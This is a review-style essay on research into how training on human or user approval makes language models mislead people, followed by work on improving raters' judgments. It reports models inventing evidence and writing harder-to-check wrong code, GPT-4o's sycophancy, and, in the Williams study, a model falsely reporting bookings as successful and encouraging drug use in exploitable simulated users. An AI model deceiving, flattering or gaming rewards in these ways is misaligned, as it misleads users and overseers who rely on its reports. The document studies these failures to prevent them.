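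People then judged the models' answers to 250 questions per task, without knowing whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. For the reading task, 35 freelancers had three minutes per answer and could consult the story. The stories average about 5,000 tokens, so the freelancers could only skim or search them. For the programming task, 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

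| | Reading, reward from story judgments | Reading, reward from Arena votes | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| False positive rate, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed, but the false positive rate rose by 24.1 percentage points in one task and 18.3 in the other (written as "24.1%" and "18.3%" in the paper's summary). In relative terms, raters became about 60% more likely to accept a wrong answer in both tasks.

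An error rate of 58.5% is worse than tossing a coin, partly because Wen and colleagues counted unsure raters as rejecting the answer, even when it was correct. This scoring doesn't inflate the false positive rate, because an unsure rater counts as having rejected the wrong answer. They calculated that rate only from questions the model got wrong both before and after training, about 100 in each comparison. If each answer got one rating, the margin of error on an increase is about 13 points, so chance is unlikely to explain any of the three increases.

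Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the setup, made more errors after RLHF, so a few gullible raters don't explain the results either. Raters also didn't put in less effort. The freelancers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds on average, compared with 540).

As a control, the researchers trained models directly on correctness and had people judge answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate increased much less than under the other rewards. In the reading task, training did not reward good explanations, and the model's weak arguments often left raters unsure. The control is the study's best evidence that the flawed reward, rather than training in general, made the wrong answers more convincing.

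### How the wrong answers changed

The reading model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but the evidence it invented before RLHF was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. In one answer about open-access journals, the RLHF-trained model supported the wrong choice with made-up economic statistics, and the rater wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". Before RLHF, the model also sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made its errors easier to notice. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent and their logical gaps were harder to see.

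The programs changed in a similar way. Raters tended to look first for common mistakes, such as code that would crash on an unusual input, and the trained model made fewer of these. Its wrong programs were also harder to follow, so raters relied more on running a few tests, which the programs often passed. On one problem, the program the model wrote before RLHF passed 58.3% of the full set of tests, and the one it wrote afterwards passed only 26.8%. The first program was clearly organized and the rater soon found its mistake, but the second passed every test the rater wrote.

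Some of these changes are improvements in themselves. A consistent argument is better than one that contradicts itself, and a program should handle unusual inputs. The changes do harm here because raters had used the flaws to recognize wrong answers, and training removed the flaws without correcting the answers.

Wen and colleagues call the result unintended, because they didn't instruct the model to mislead anyone or train it on examples of deception. They contrast it with earlier research in which developers deliberately built misleading models. A detector based on a model's internal activations had worked almost perfectly on one of those models, but it did little better than chance on the wrong programs in this experiment.

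### What the models could see

The paper appeared in 2025 at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. A year later, the conference listed a critique by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but argue that the experiment's training setup was too unrealistic to reveal much about ordinary RLHF.

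While reusing the experiment's code for their own project, they found two problems in the reading task. First, the reward model's input included the question, the two options and the argument, but not the story, so the model could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check whether it was right.

Second, the language model saw only the first 482 tokens of each story during RLHF, less than a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to determine the correct answer, and it judged that about 88% didn't. GPT-4o makes mistakes, but it answered more than 90% of the questions correctly with the full story, so the estimate is probably close.

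In repeats of the original training, the model picked the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others, so it was in effect arguing for an answer chosen in advance. For most of these stories, no amount of effort could have produced a reliably correct answer, so the model could raise its reward only by arguing better.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the reward model based on Arena votes, and made three changes:

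1. They gave the full story to both the language model and the reward model.
2. They replaced Llama 2 7B with Llama 3.1 8B, which can read much longer texts.
3. They changed the prompts, so that the language model reasoned before it answered and the reward model was told which quotations matched the story word for word.

RLHF made the model better at the task, raising accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment accuracy had stayed near 50%.

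They also tested the new model and prompts with the stories missing or shortened again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which shows that access to the story was necessary for the improvement. But even without the full stories, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so either the newer model or the new prompts must have removed the original pattern. They lacked the computing time to find out which. The marked quotations may have mattered, since inventing evidence was one of the ways the original model misled people.

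### The reply and the remaining disagreement

The original researchers replied that the limits were deliberate, because a person with a few minutes can't check a long article, and a reward model that doesn't see the article imitates a realistic rater. They added that popular training software often shortens texts, and that companies with less computing power than the leading ones may still have to shorten them. They also argued that a flawed reward is not the same as a reward for deception, although they accepted that intention is a matter of degree.

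The first part of the reply is only partly convincing. Three minutes is very little time with a story, but the freelancers in the same experiment did have the story on their screens. Chandna and colleagues point out that earlier experiments that withheld the story from human judges gave them other help, such as verified quotations or an opponent who argued for the other answer.

The defence also doesn't cover the shortened stories given to the language model. In this experiment the model, like its raters, usually didn't know the answer, whereas the usual worry about human feedback is that a model may know more than its raters and use that knowledge to mislead them.

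The critique is also limited, because it tested only one of the three setups and had no human raters. Higher accuracy doesn't show whether the remaining wrong answers became more convincing. Suppose accuracy rises from 49% to 72%, while the false positive rate rises from 46.7% to 70.2%, as it did in the original experiment with Arena votes. Out of 100 answers, about 20 would be both wrong and approved, down from about 24. Users would be misled less often, even though each remaining wrong answer would be considerably more convincing. Chandna and colleagues argue that a model has to exploit its reward model before it can exploit people, and they saw no sign of reward model exploitation. But a model can become more accurate and more persuasive at the same time, and both changes can raise its reward.

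The programming result is harder to dismiss. The experiment's code cut off the problem description in roughly a third of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that raters found hard to read. But Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect, and they didn't rerun the experiment. The result's main weakness as evidence about approval is that no human judgments went into the reward. The model was trained to pass two easy tests, and people then checked its programs in much the same way.

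So the human results still stand for the models that Wen and colleagues trained. People accepted more wrong answers after training, and what the models learned from an automatic reward also worked on people they had never encountered. This transfer matters because a model can often raise its reward in ways that people would reject at once. The experiment is much weaker evidence of how large the effect is in a well-built training process, where the model can usually find the right answer and the reward model has some way to recognize it.

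A better experiment would give the language model the full story in every condition and vary only how much of it the raters or reward model were given. People would then judge the model's answers to questions it got wrong both before and after training. If the false positive rate rose only when the reward model didn't have the story, developers could prevent much of the harm by giving raters better access to the evidence. If it rose even when the reward model had the full story, the problem would be in how people judge arguments. The experiment would also need larger models, since those in the original study and the critique had only 7 or 8 billion parameters.

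### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a related problem in an update to GPT-4o that the company released on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began to withdraw on April 28. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. For this update, it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update, taken together, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, which probably made the shift towards sycophancy larger. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says it had paid too much attention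 to short-term feedback.

OpenAI's checks before release also relied partly on approval. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release check for sycophancy and decided to trust the positive results from users. Approval had therefore influenced both the training and the decision to release, so that decision was likely to share the training's weaknesses.

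This is good evidence that optimizing for user ratings can damage a widely used model, but it doesn't show how much of the damage the ratings caused. The update combined several changes, including changes to memory and the use of fresher data, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI published no comparison with a version trained without the thumbs-up data.

The episode also isn't direct evidence that wrong answers became more convincing, because OpenAI didn't report how often users believed false statements before and after the update. The quick public reaction shows that many people recognized the flattery. A model that had become better at defending a wrong drug dose might not have caused that reaction, since the people it misled would have had no reason to complain.

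### When users' reactions become the reward

Other companies have found more specific faults in user reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the models behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The aim was engaging conversation rather than accuracy. Meta built models to predict reactions such as a thumbs-up, but found these models unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning.

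One reason was that users often gave no reaction when a character asked a clarifying question, then gave a thumbs-up to the concrete answer that followed. A model rewarded for thumbs-ups would learn to give a long answer immediately, even if it needed to ask something first. Users also tended to react at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries and flattery are common, so the reward favoured those too. Meta used the predicted reactions only to help choose training examples, and relied mainly on the preferences of trained annotators.

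*CharacterFlywheel* also describes a failed version of the model. Meta's reward model for user conversations scored it above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for most successful versions, but the depth of engagement fell by 2.9% in a test with real users. The failed version also used far more emojis than earlier ones. It had exploited the reward model without winning over the users whose preferences the reward model was supposed to represent. Meta afterwards treated a win rate above 65% as a warning sign.

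*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a model that learned to say goodbye more often when trained to earn "love" reactions, which people had often given to affectionate goodbyes. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% with a moderate weight on the reactions and to 2.8% with a heavy one. With the heavy weight, the model sometimes said goodbye repeatedly. This habit is easy to notice and fairly harmless, but a learned cue that looked like good advice would be harder to spot.

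Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied more serious failures with simulated users. They trained Llama 3 8B with a method that can learn from separate positive and negative ratings. In one set of conversations, a user asked the model to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that only the model could see. Simulated users tended to give negative feedback when told about the error, and the model learned to say the booking had succeeded.

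The researchers then used another AI model to filter out training conversations that it judged harmful. This stopped the trained model from falsely claiming to have made bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. This manipulation is harder to detect than the false claims, which users would eventually have discovered.

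In another set of conversations, the model played a therapist, and only 2% of the simulated users were "gameable", meaning they would reward the model for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug use. The model learned to recognize these users from descriptions of their character and past behaviour, and encouraged them while giving the others appropriate advice. It scored about the same as before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, because those tests rarely contained the details that triggered the harmful encouragement.

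These experiments show what training can do when the feedback has such weaknesses. They don't measure how often real users have them, because AI models played the users and the researchers designed the situations to reward bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some setups were unrealistic, but argue that the 2% result makes this less important, since a small minority of exploitable users is enough. That is reasonable, but those users may be harder to identify from real conversations than from the simulated descriptions.

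### Why users may be easier to exploit than annotators

A model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. Users, however, reveal a good deal about themselves in conversation, and a product with a memory may keep details from earlier conversations, so the model can learn which answers please which people. Williams and colleagues note that annotators who hold the conversations themselves, as Anthropic's early raters did, are an exception, because they also reveal information about themselves.

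The timing of feedback also matters. The traveller with the false booking will find out at the airport, but she may have given the thumbs-up weeks earlier. Developers could ask users to rate an answer again later, and after the GPT-4o update OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Developers can also give annotators the record of what the booking tool did, reference material, and enough time to use both.

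None of this makes annotators reliable, but a developer can test them on answers with gold labels and has more ways to improve their judgments than those of users. It has much less control over who clicks a thumbs-up button, or why.

Williams and colleagues treated the results with human raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* as a conservative estimate of what would happen with users, because annotators should be harder to exploit. Chandna and colleagues' critique weakens that inference, since the reward in the reading task was based on less information than an ordinary annotator would have. They accept that optimizing for user feedback has led production systems to mislead people, but they doubt that standard training on annotators' judgments does so to a similar degree.

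## Accountability, written justification and considering the opposite

Developers can require paid annotators to answer for their ratings, write down their reasons, or imagine that the opposite conclusion is true. They can't ask this of users who click a thumbs-up button. Psychologists tried all three techniques on other kinds of judgment decades before RLHF existed and found that each can backfire.

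### Answering to someone

In this research, accountability means expecting to justify one's judgment to another person. Someone who expects questions has a reason to look for flaws in her own view first, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock calls preemptive self-criticism. But she can also avoid this effort by guessing what the other person thinks and agreeing with it.

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. They concluded that self-critical thinking is most likely when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain it to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, cares about accuracy, and is more interested in how people reached a judgment than in what it was. Few real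 arrangements meet all these conditions. Tetlock told Beck (2017), in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, that most forms of accountability don't improve judgment.

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested some of these conditions on 325 people, who gave their opinions on subjects such as capital punishment and university tuition. Some expected to stay anonymous, while others expected to defend their opinions to a liberal, a conservative or someone whose views they didn't know. Some wrote down their thoughts before stating an opinion and others afterwards.

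People who knew the audience's views shifted their own towards them. People who didn't know those views, and hadn't yet stated an opinion, thought in more complex ways. For example, they might weigh the horror of some murders against the risk of executing an innocent person. Those who had already stated an opinion put more of their effort into defending it.

These questions had no correct answers, so the experiment doesn't show that complex thought is more accurate. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, cite better evidence from earlier experiments, where accountability made people's predictions about others more accurate and less overconfident, and stopped the first evidence they saw from dominating their judgment of a legal case. If accountability affected raters similarly, it would weaken the halo effect of a good opening paragraph.

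Tetlock and Boettger's experiment shows one way accountability can do harm. In one task, students predicted another student's grades from the number of hours he studied each week, either 3 or 31. Some also read irrelevant details, such as how often he played tennis. These details made the predictions less extreme, especially among students who expected to justify them. Accountable students also made more use of relevant extra information. They tried to use all the information they had, but were no better at judging which of it was useful.

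Averaging is one simple way to produce this effect. Suppose a rater scores each statement in an answer from −10 (a dangerous error) to 10, then averages the scores. An answer containing only a dangerous dose scores −10. Adding four irrelevant statements, each scored 0, raises the average to −2, although a patient who followed the answer would still take the same dose. If accountable raters judge this way, padding would work better on them than on careless raters.

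### Auditing raters

Many audits of raters don't meet Lerner and Tetlock's conditions. If a developer scores raters by their agreement with the majority, the audience is the other raters, and a rater can often guess their views. Suppose a polished wrong answer fools 70% of raters. A rater who reports the error will agree with a randomly chosen colleague 30% of the time, compared with 70% if she keeps quiet. The easiest way to predict other raters' choices is to look at the cue that sways them, so even a careful rater can learn from this kind of audit to follow that cue.

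Comparing raters with the employer's own labels is better if someone set those labels by checking the facts. Otherwise, raters may learn the employer's tastes. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of managers, found that accountability doesn't always lead them to emphasize the most accurate information. They may instead emphasize what is acceptable to the people they answer to. A rater whose reviewers keep correcting her towards the longer answer will soon learn that they prefer longer answers.

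A developer could come closer to the favourable conditions by telling raters at the start that a reviewer will ask them to explain a few randomly chosen decisions. The reviewer would have to ask about good decisions as well as bad ones, because asking only about mistakes would reveal the reviewer's opinion. If a rater spends three minutes on each comparison and has a ten-minute interview after every 50, the interviews add about 7% to her working time and also take up the reviewer's time.

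The advice to judge people on how they think rather than on whether they turn out to be right may not hold over longer periods. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand people to different kinds of accountability in a ten-month forecasting tournament, with questions such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. Forecasters held accountable for their accuracy did better than those held accountable for following good-practice guidelines, and the gap grew over time. But those held accountable for following the guidelines shared knowledge that was more useful to others.

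Events eventually showed which forecasts were right. Ratings have no such check unless a developer adds items with gold labels, which can be expensive. But many raters can judge the same item. If an expert spends an hour establishing one label and 60 raters see the item, that is one minute of expert time per rater.

Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, warn that people can game accuracy scores by taking on easier questions, and that rules about process can turn into rituals. They also point out that when people can't tell cases apart, accountability can only change which mistakes they make. A rater who loses pay for missed errors, but not for false alarms, may simply reject more answers.

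Hidden gold labels are probably the form of accountability that best withstands optimized outputs, because a rater can't pass just by agreeing with colleagues. The test items still need regular replacement. If they all come from last year's model, raters have no incentive to learn to catch the errors that training has since made more convincing. Tetlock and Mellers also cite research in which accountability made people more susceptible to plausible but faulty reasoning, which optimization for approval may produce.

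### Reasons before and after the choice

Whether a written justification helps depends partly on when the rater writes it. The experiment on political opinions suggests that writing down one's reasoning is more useful before committing to an opinion. Asking InstructGPT's raters about an answer's faults before asking for its overall score, instead of afterwards, would have taken no extra time and given them less reason to defend a score.

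The kind of reason a rater gives also matters. A rater would struggle to write "The label says 20 mg and the answer says 40 mg" without looking up the dose, but can write "Answer A is clearer and more thorough" without checking anything. If a developer accepts both kinds of reason, a hurried rater will learn to give the second.

Asking for reasons can change what people choose. In 1993, Timothy Wilson and colleagues let students pick a poster to take home. Those who first had to think about their reasons tended to choose a different kind of poster from the others, and were less satisfied with it three weeks later. The researchers suggested that people looking for reasons focus on features that are easy to put into words, even if these had little to do with their original preference.

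Choosing a poster is a matter of taste, so the result may not carry over to judgments of accuracy. The concern is still reasonable, because a model can supply length, headings, citations and technical detail, and raters can easily give these as reasons for approving of its answer. A rater who picked the technical explanation of the seasons could write that it gives exact distances and names a study. Both statements would be true even though the explanation is wrong.

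Asking raters to point to evidence is more promising. In 2016, Tyler McDonnell and colleagues collected about 10,000 judgments from crowdworkers on whether web pages were relevant to a search. Having workers support their judgments with an excerpt from the page made the judgments more reliable and took experienced workers almost no extra time.

An excerpt can show that a page is relevant, but not that a claim in it is true. To check a model's answer, raters would have to quote a source outside that answer. The test cases that programmers supplied in *FindTheFlaws* served a similar purpose, but there was no comparison group without this requirement, so it is unclear how much the requirement helped.

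Open-ended reasons take longer to write. If a comparison takes three minutes and the justification another two, a rater's output falls from 20 comparisons an hour to 12. At the £0.60 per pair that Hosking and colleagues paid, her earnings would fall from £12 an hour to £7.20, and she would have a strong incentive to paste in stock phrases or have a chatbot write her reasons. A developer could avoid some of this by paying by the hour, or by requiring justifications for only a random sample of choices. If the developer uses a sample, the rater should know before she judges an item whether she will have to justify her choice.

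### Imagining the opposite result

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, argue that several biases come from failing to consider possibilities that conflict with one's current beliefs. Their first experiment revisited people's tendency to judge a study by whether its result suits them. They told some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and others to ask themselves whether they would have given the same study the same rating if it had come out the other way. A second experiment applied the idea to how people test their impressions of someone's personality.

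In both experiments, considering the opposite reduced bias more than the instruction to be fair did. A likely reason is that most people already think they are being fair, so the instruction gives them nothing new to do. Considering the opposite gives them a specific comparison to make. For example, a rater who supports the death penalty might ask, "Would I accept this study's method if it had found no deterrence?"

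Considering the opposite also reduces anchoring. In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) gave experts a number that could serve as an anchor, then asked them for estimates. Listing arguments against the number reduced its influence, as the selective recall theory of anchoring predicts. By contrast, *Magic of Figures* reports that financial incentives, or even comprehensive information about anchoring, usually don't protect people from it.

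In a second study, Mussweiler and his co-authors found that the effects of the anchor and the counterarguments were additive. For example, if a model's figure of 40 mg raises a rater's estimate of a dose by 10 mg and thinking of objections lowers it by 6 mg, the net increase is 4 mg. The objections bring her closer to the correct dose if it is 20 mg, but further from it if it is 40 mg. She can't determine which dose is correct by considering the opposite, so she still has to look it up.

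She also shouldn't have to think of too many objections. In 2002, Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shari Stocker found that asking people for many thoughts about how events could have turned out differently increased hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known outcome as having been predictable all along. People seem to take the difficulty of finding the later thoughts as evidence that no other outcome was likely.

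This makes the technique vulnerable to wrong answers whose flaws are hard to find. A rater asked to object to a clumsy answer will quickly think of something. If training has removed the contradictions and obvious mistakes, she may struggle to find an objection, and then trust the answer more than if nobody had asked her to try. Asking for only one objection should limit this risk, and takes perhaps a minute. Giving her ready-made objections would avoid it, but then she has to rely on whoever wrote them.

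### Arguments for both answers

Recchia and colleagues tried this in a preliminary experiment, before their longer study of online research. Each of 192 participants answered four two-option questions on law, medicine and Lojban. They made a first guess, talked to GPT-3.5 and gave a final answer with a probability. Before the conversation, half of them also read two model-written arguments, one for each option. Nobody could use outside sources.

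The researchers chose each person's four questions so that the model's direct answer was right on exactly three, which fixed its accuracy at 75% in advance.

| | Conversation only | Arguments for both answers, then conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 69% | 73% |
| 95% confidence interval | 65% to 73% | 69% to 77% |
| Increase in odds given to the model's answer | 5.0 times | 2.9 times |
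| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.329 | 0.376 |

Neither group beat the model. Only the group without the arguments did significantly worse than it, but the two groups' gains in accuracy did not differ significantly, so this doesn't show that the arguments helped.

The arguments did make people defer less to the model. Someone who started out 50% sure of the model's answer would typically end up about 83% sure after conversation alone, and about 74% sure if they also read both arguments. In an exploratory analysis, people who read the arguments were significantly more accurate when the model was wrong. The model was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so if those questions account for the whole four-point difference in overall accuracy, the arguments raised accuracy on them by about 16 points.

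That would be a substantial gain for a method that adds only a few minutes of reading. But the researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance, and the result needs repeating. The group that read the arguments also had a worse Brier score, which penalizes confident mistakes and unwarranted doubt. Recchia and colleagues think the other group scored better because it put more trust in a model that was usually right.

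Participants overcame a wrong answer from GPT-3.5 in 72 of 192 cases (about 38%). In 20 of the 72, the model had supported the correct option during the conversation, so participants only had to accept it. In 40, they drew out a contradiction, combined information from several replies to find the answer, or did both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that is consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

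Half of the participants also knew they could earn a £6 bonus, but this made no significant difference. The bonus, which nobody earned, was a weak test of paying for accuracy because it depended on whether GPT-3.5 could answer other questions better by imitating how the participant had questioned it.

Other experiments have favoured hearing both sides. In 2025, Salman Rahman and colleagues reported that people judged disputed claims about COVID-19 more accurately when two AI systems argued opposite sides than when they consulted a single AI adviser. But the benefit depends on what the single adviser does. Recchia and colleagues note that in some earlier research the adviser had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so trusting it was a poor strategy. It is much harder to improve on trusting a model that is right 75% of the time.

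As a model improves, hearing both sides may lower a rater's overall accuracy. Suppose it helps her judge 16 more of every 100 wrong answers correctly, but makes her misjudge two more of every 100 right ones. Her overall accuracy rises only if more than about 11% of the model's answers are wrong. If 5% are wrong, it falls by about one point. A developer who mainly wants to find errors might accept that. Recchia and colleagues saw no such loss on right answers, but they cite a 2024 experiment in which Kenton and colleagues did see one, using weak AI models as the judges.

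The method also assumes that the correct side is easier to defend. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes OpenAI experiments in which dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language or arguments whose flaws were hard to find. Training the model that writes the arguments on raters' verdicts would optimize the wrong side's case as well as the right side's.

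### Delays, first answers and training

Making raters wait for the model's answer, or commit to their own before they see it, can reduce deference without requiring them to write anything. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested both kinds of design with 199 people. The designs reduced reliance on wrong AI advice more than showing people an explanation did, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

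Making a first guess did not protect the participants in Recchia and colleagues' main experiment, but it may help when the rater knows something about the subject. A pharmacist who has written down 20 mg will notice when the model's answer is 40 mg, while someone who has picked between two Lojban sentences at random has no reason to defend that choice.

A delay gives a rater time but no new information. UK AISI lists it as an open question whether more time for reflection helps overall, given that raters then produce less data. UK AISI suggests that raters decide quickly on very easy and very hard items, which would leave the extra time for items where thinking can change the verdict. Raters may not be able to tell which items those are, particularly if the model's training has made hard items look easy.

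Training helped the *BMJ*'s reviewers only slightly and temporarily. Lessons about particular cues can also go out of date. A course that taught raters to distrust long answers would do little good if the next model wrote short, overconfident ones.

### Critiques written by AI

In an experiment by Saunders and colleagues, AI-written critiques helped people find more flaws. Such critiques may also save raters time. The main danger is that raters stop judging for themselves.

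Bridgers (2024), in *Scalable Oversight*, describes this problem in research at Google DeepMind, where raters checked facts with the help of an AI assistant that searched for evidence and wrote a report. Average accuracy can rise even though raters do worse than they would alone whenever the assistant is wrong. Bridgers gave no figures, but an invented example shows why the average is a poor guide:

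| | Assistant right (80 items) | Assistant wrong (20 items) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters alone | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Raters with the assistant | 76 | 6 | 82 |

The assistant adds 12 correct judgments per 100 items. Suppose developers train a model on the assisted ratings, and its answers shift towards the kind the assistant misjudges. If those answers grow from 20% to 50% of the total, assisted raters will be right only about 63% of the time, less than the 70% they managed alone.

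Hiding the assistant's verdict may reduce this risk. In 2025, Google DeepMind researchers reported that people relied too heavily on a fact-checking assistant when they saw its labels, explanations and confidence. Showing them only the search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. A rater who works from the evidence spends longer reading, but she has a chance of noticing when the assistant is wrong.
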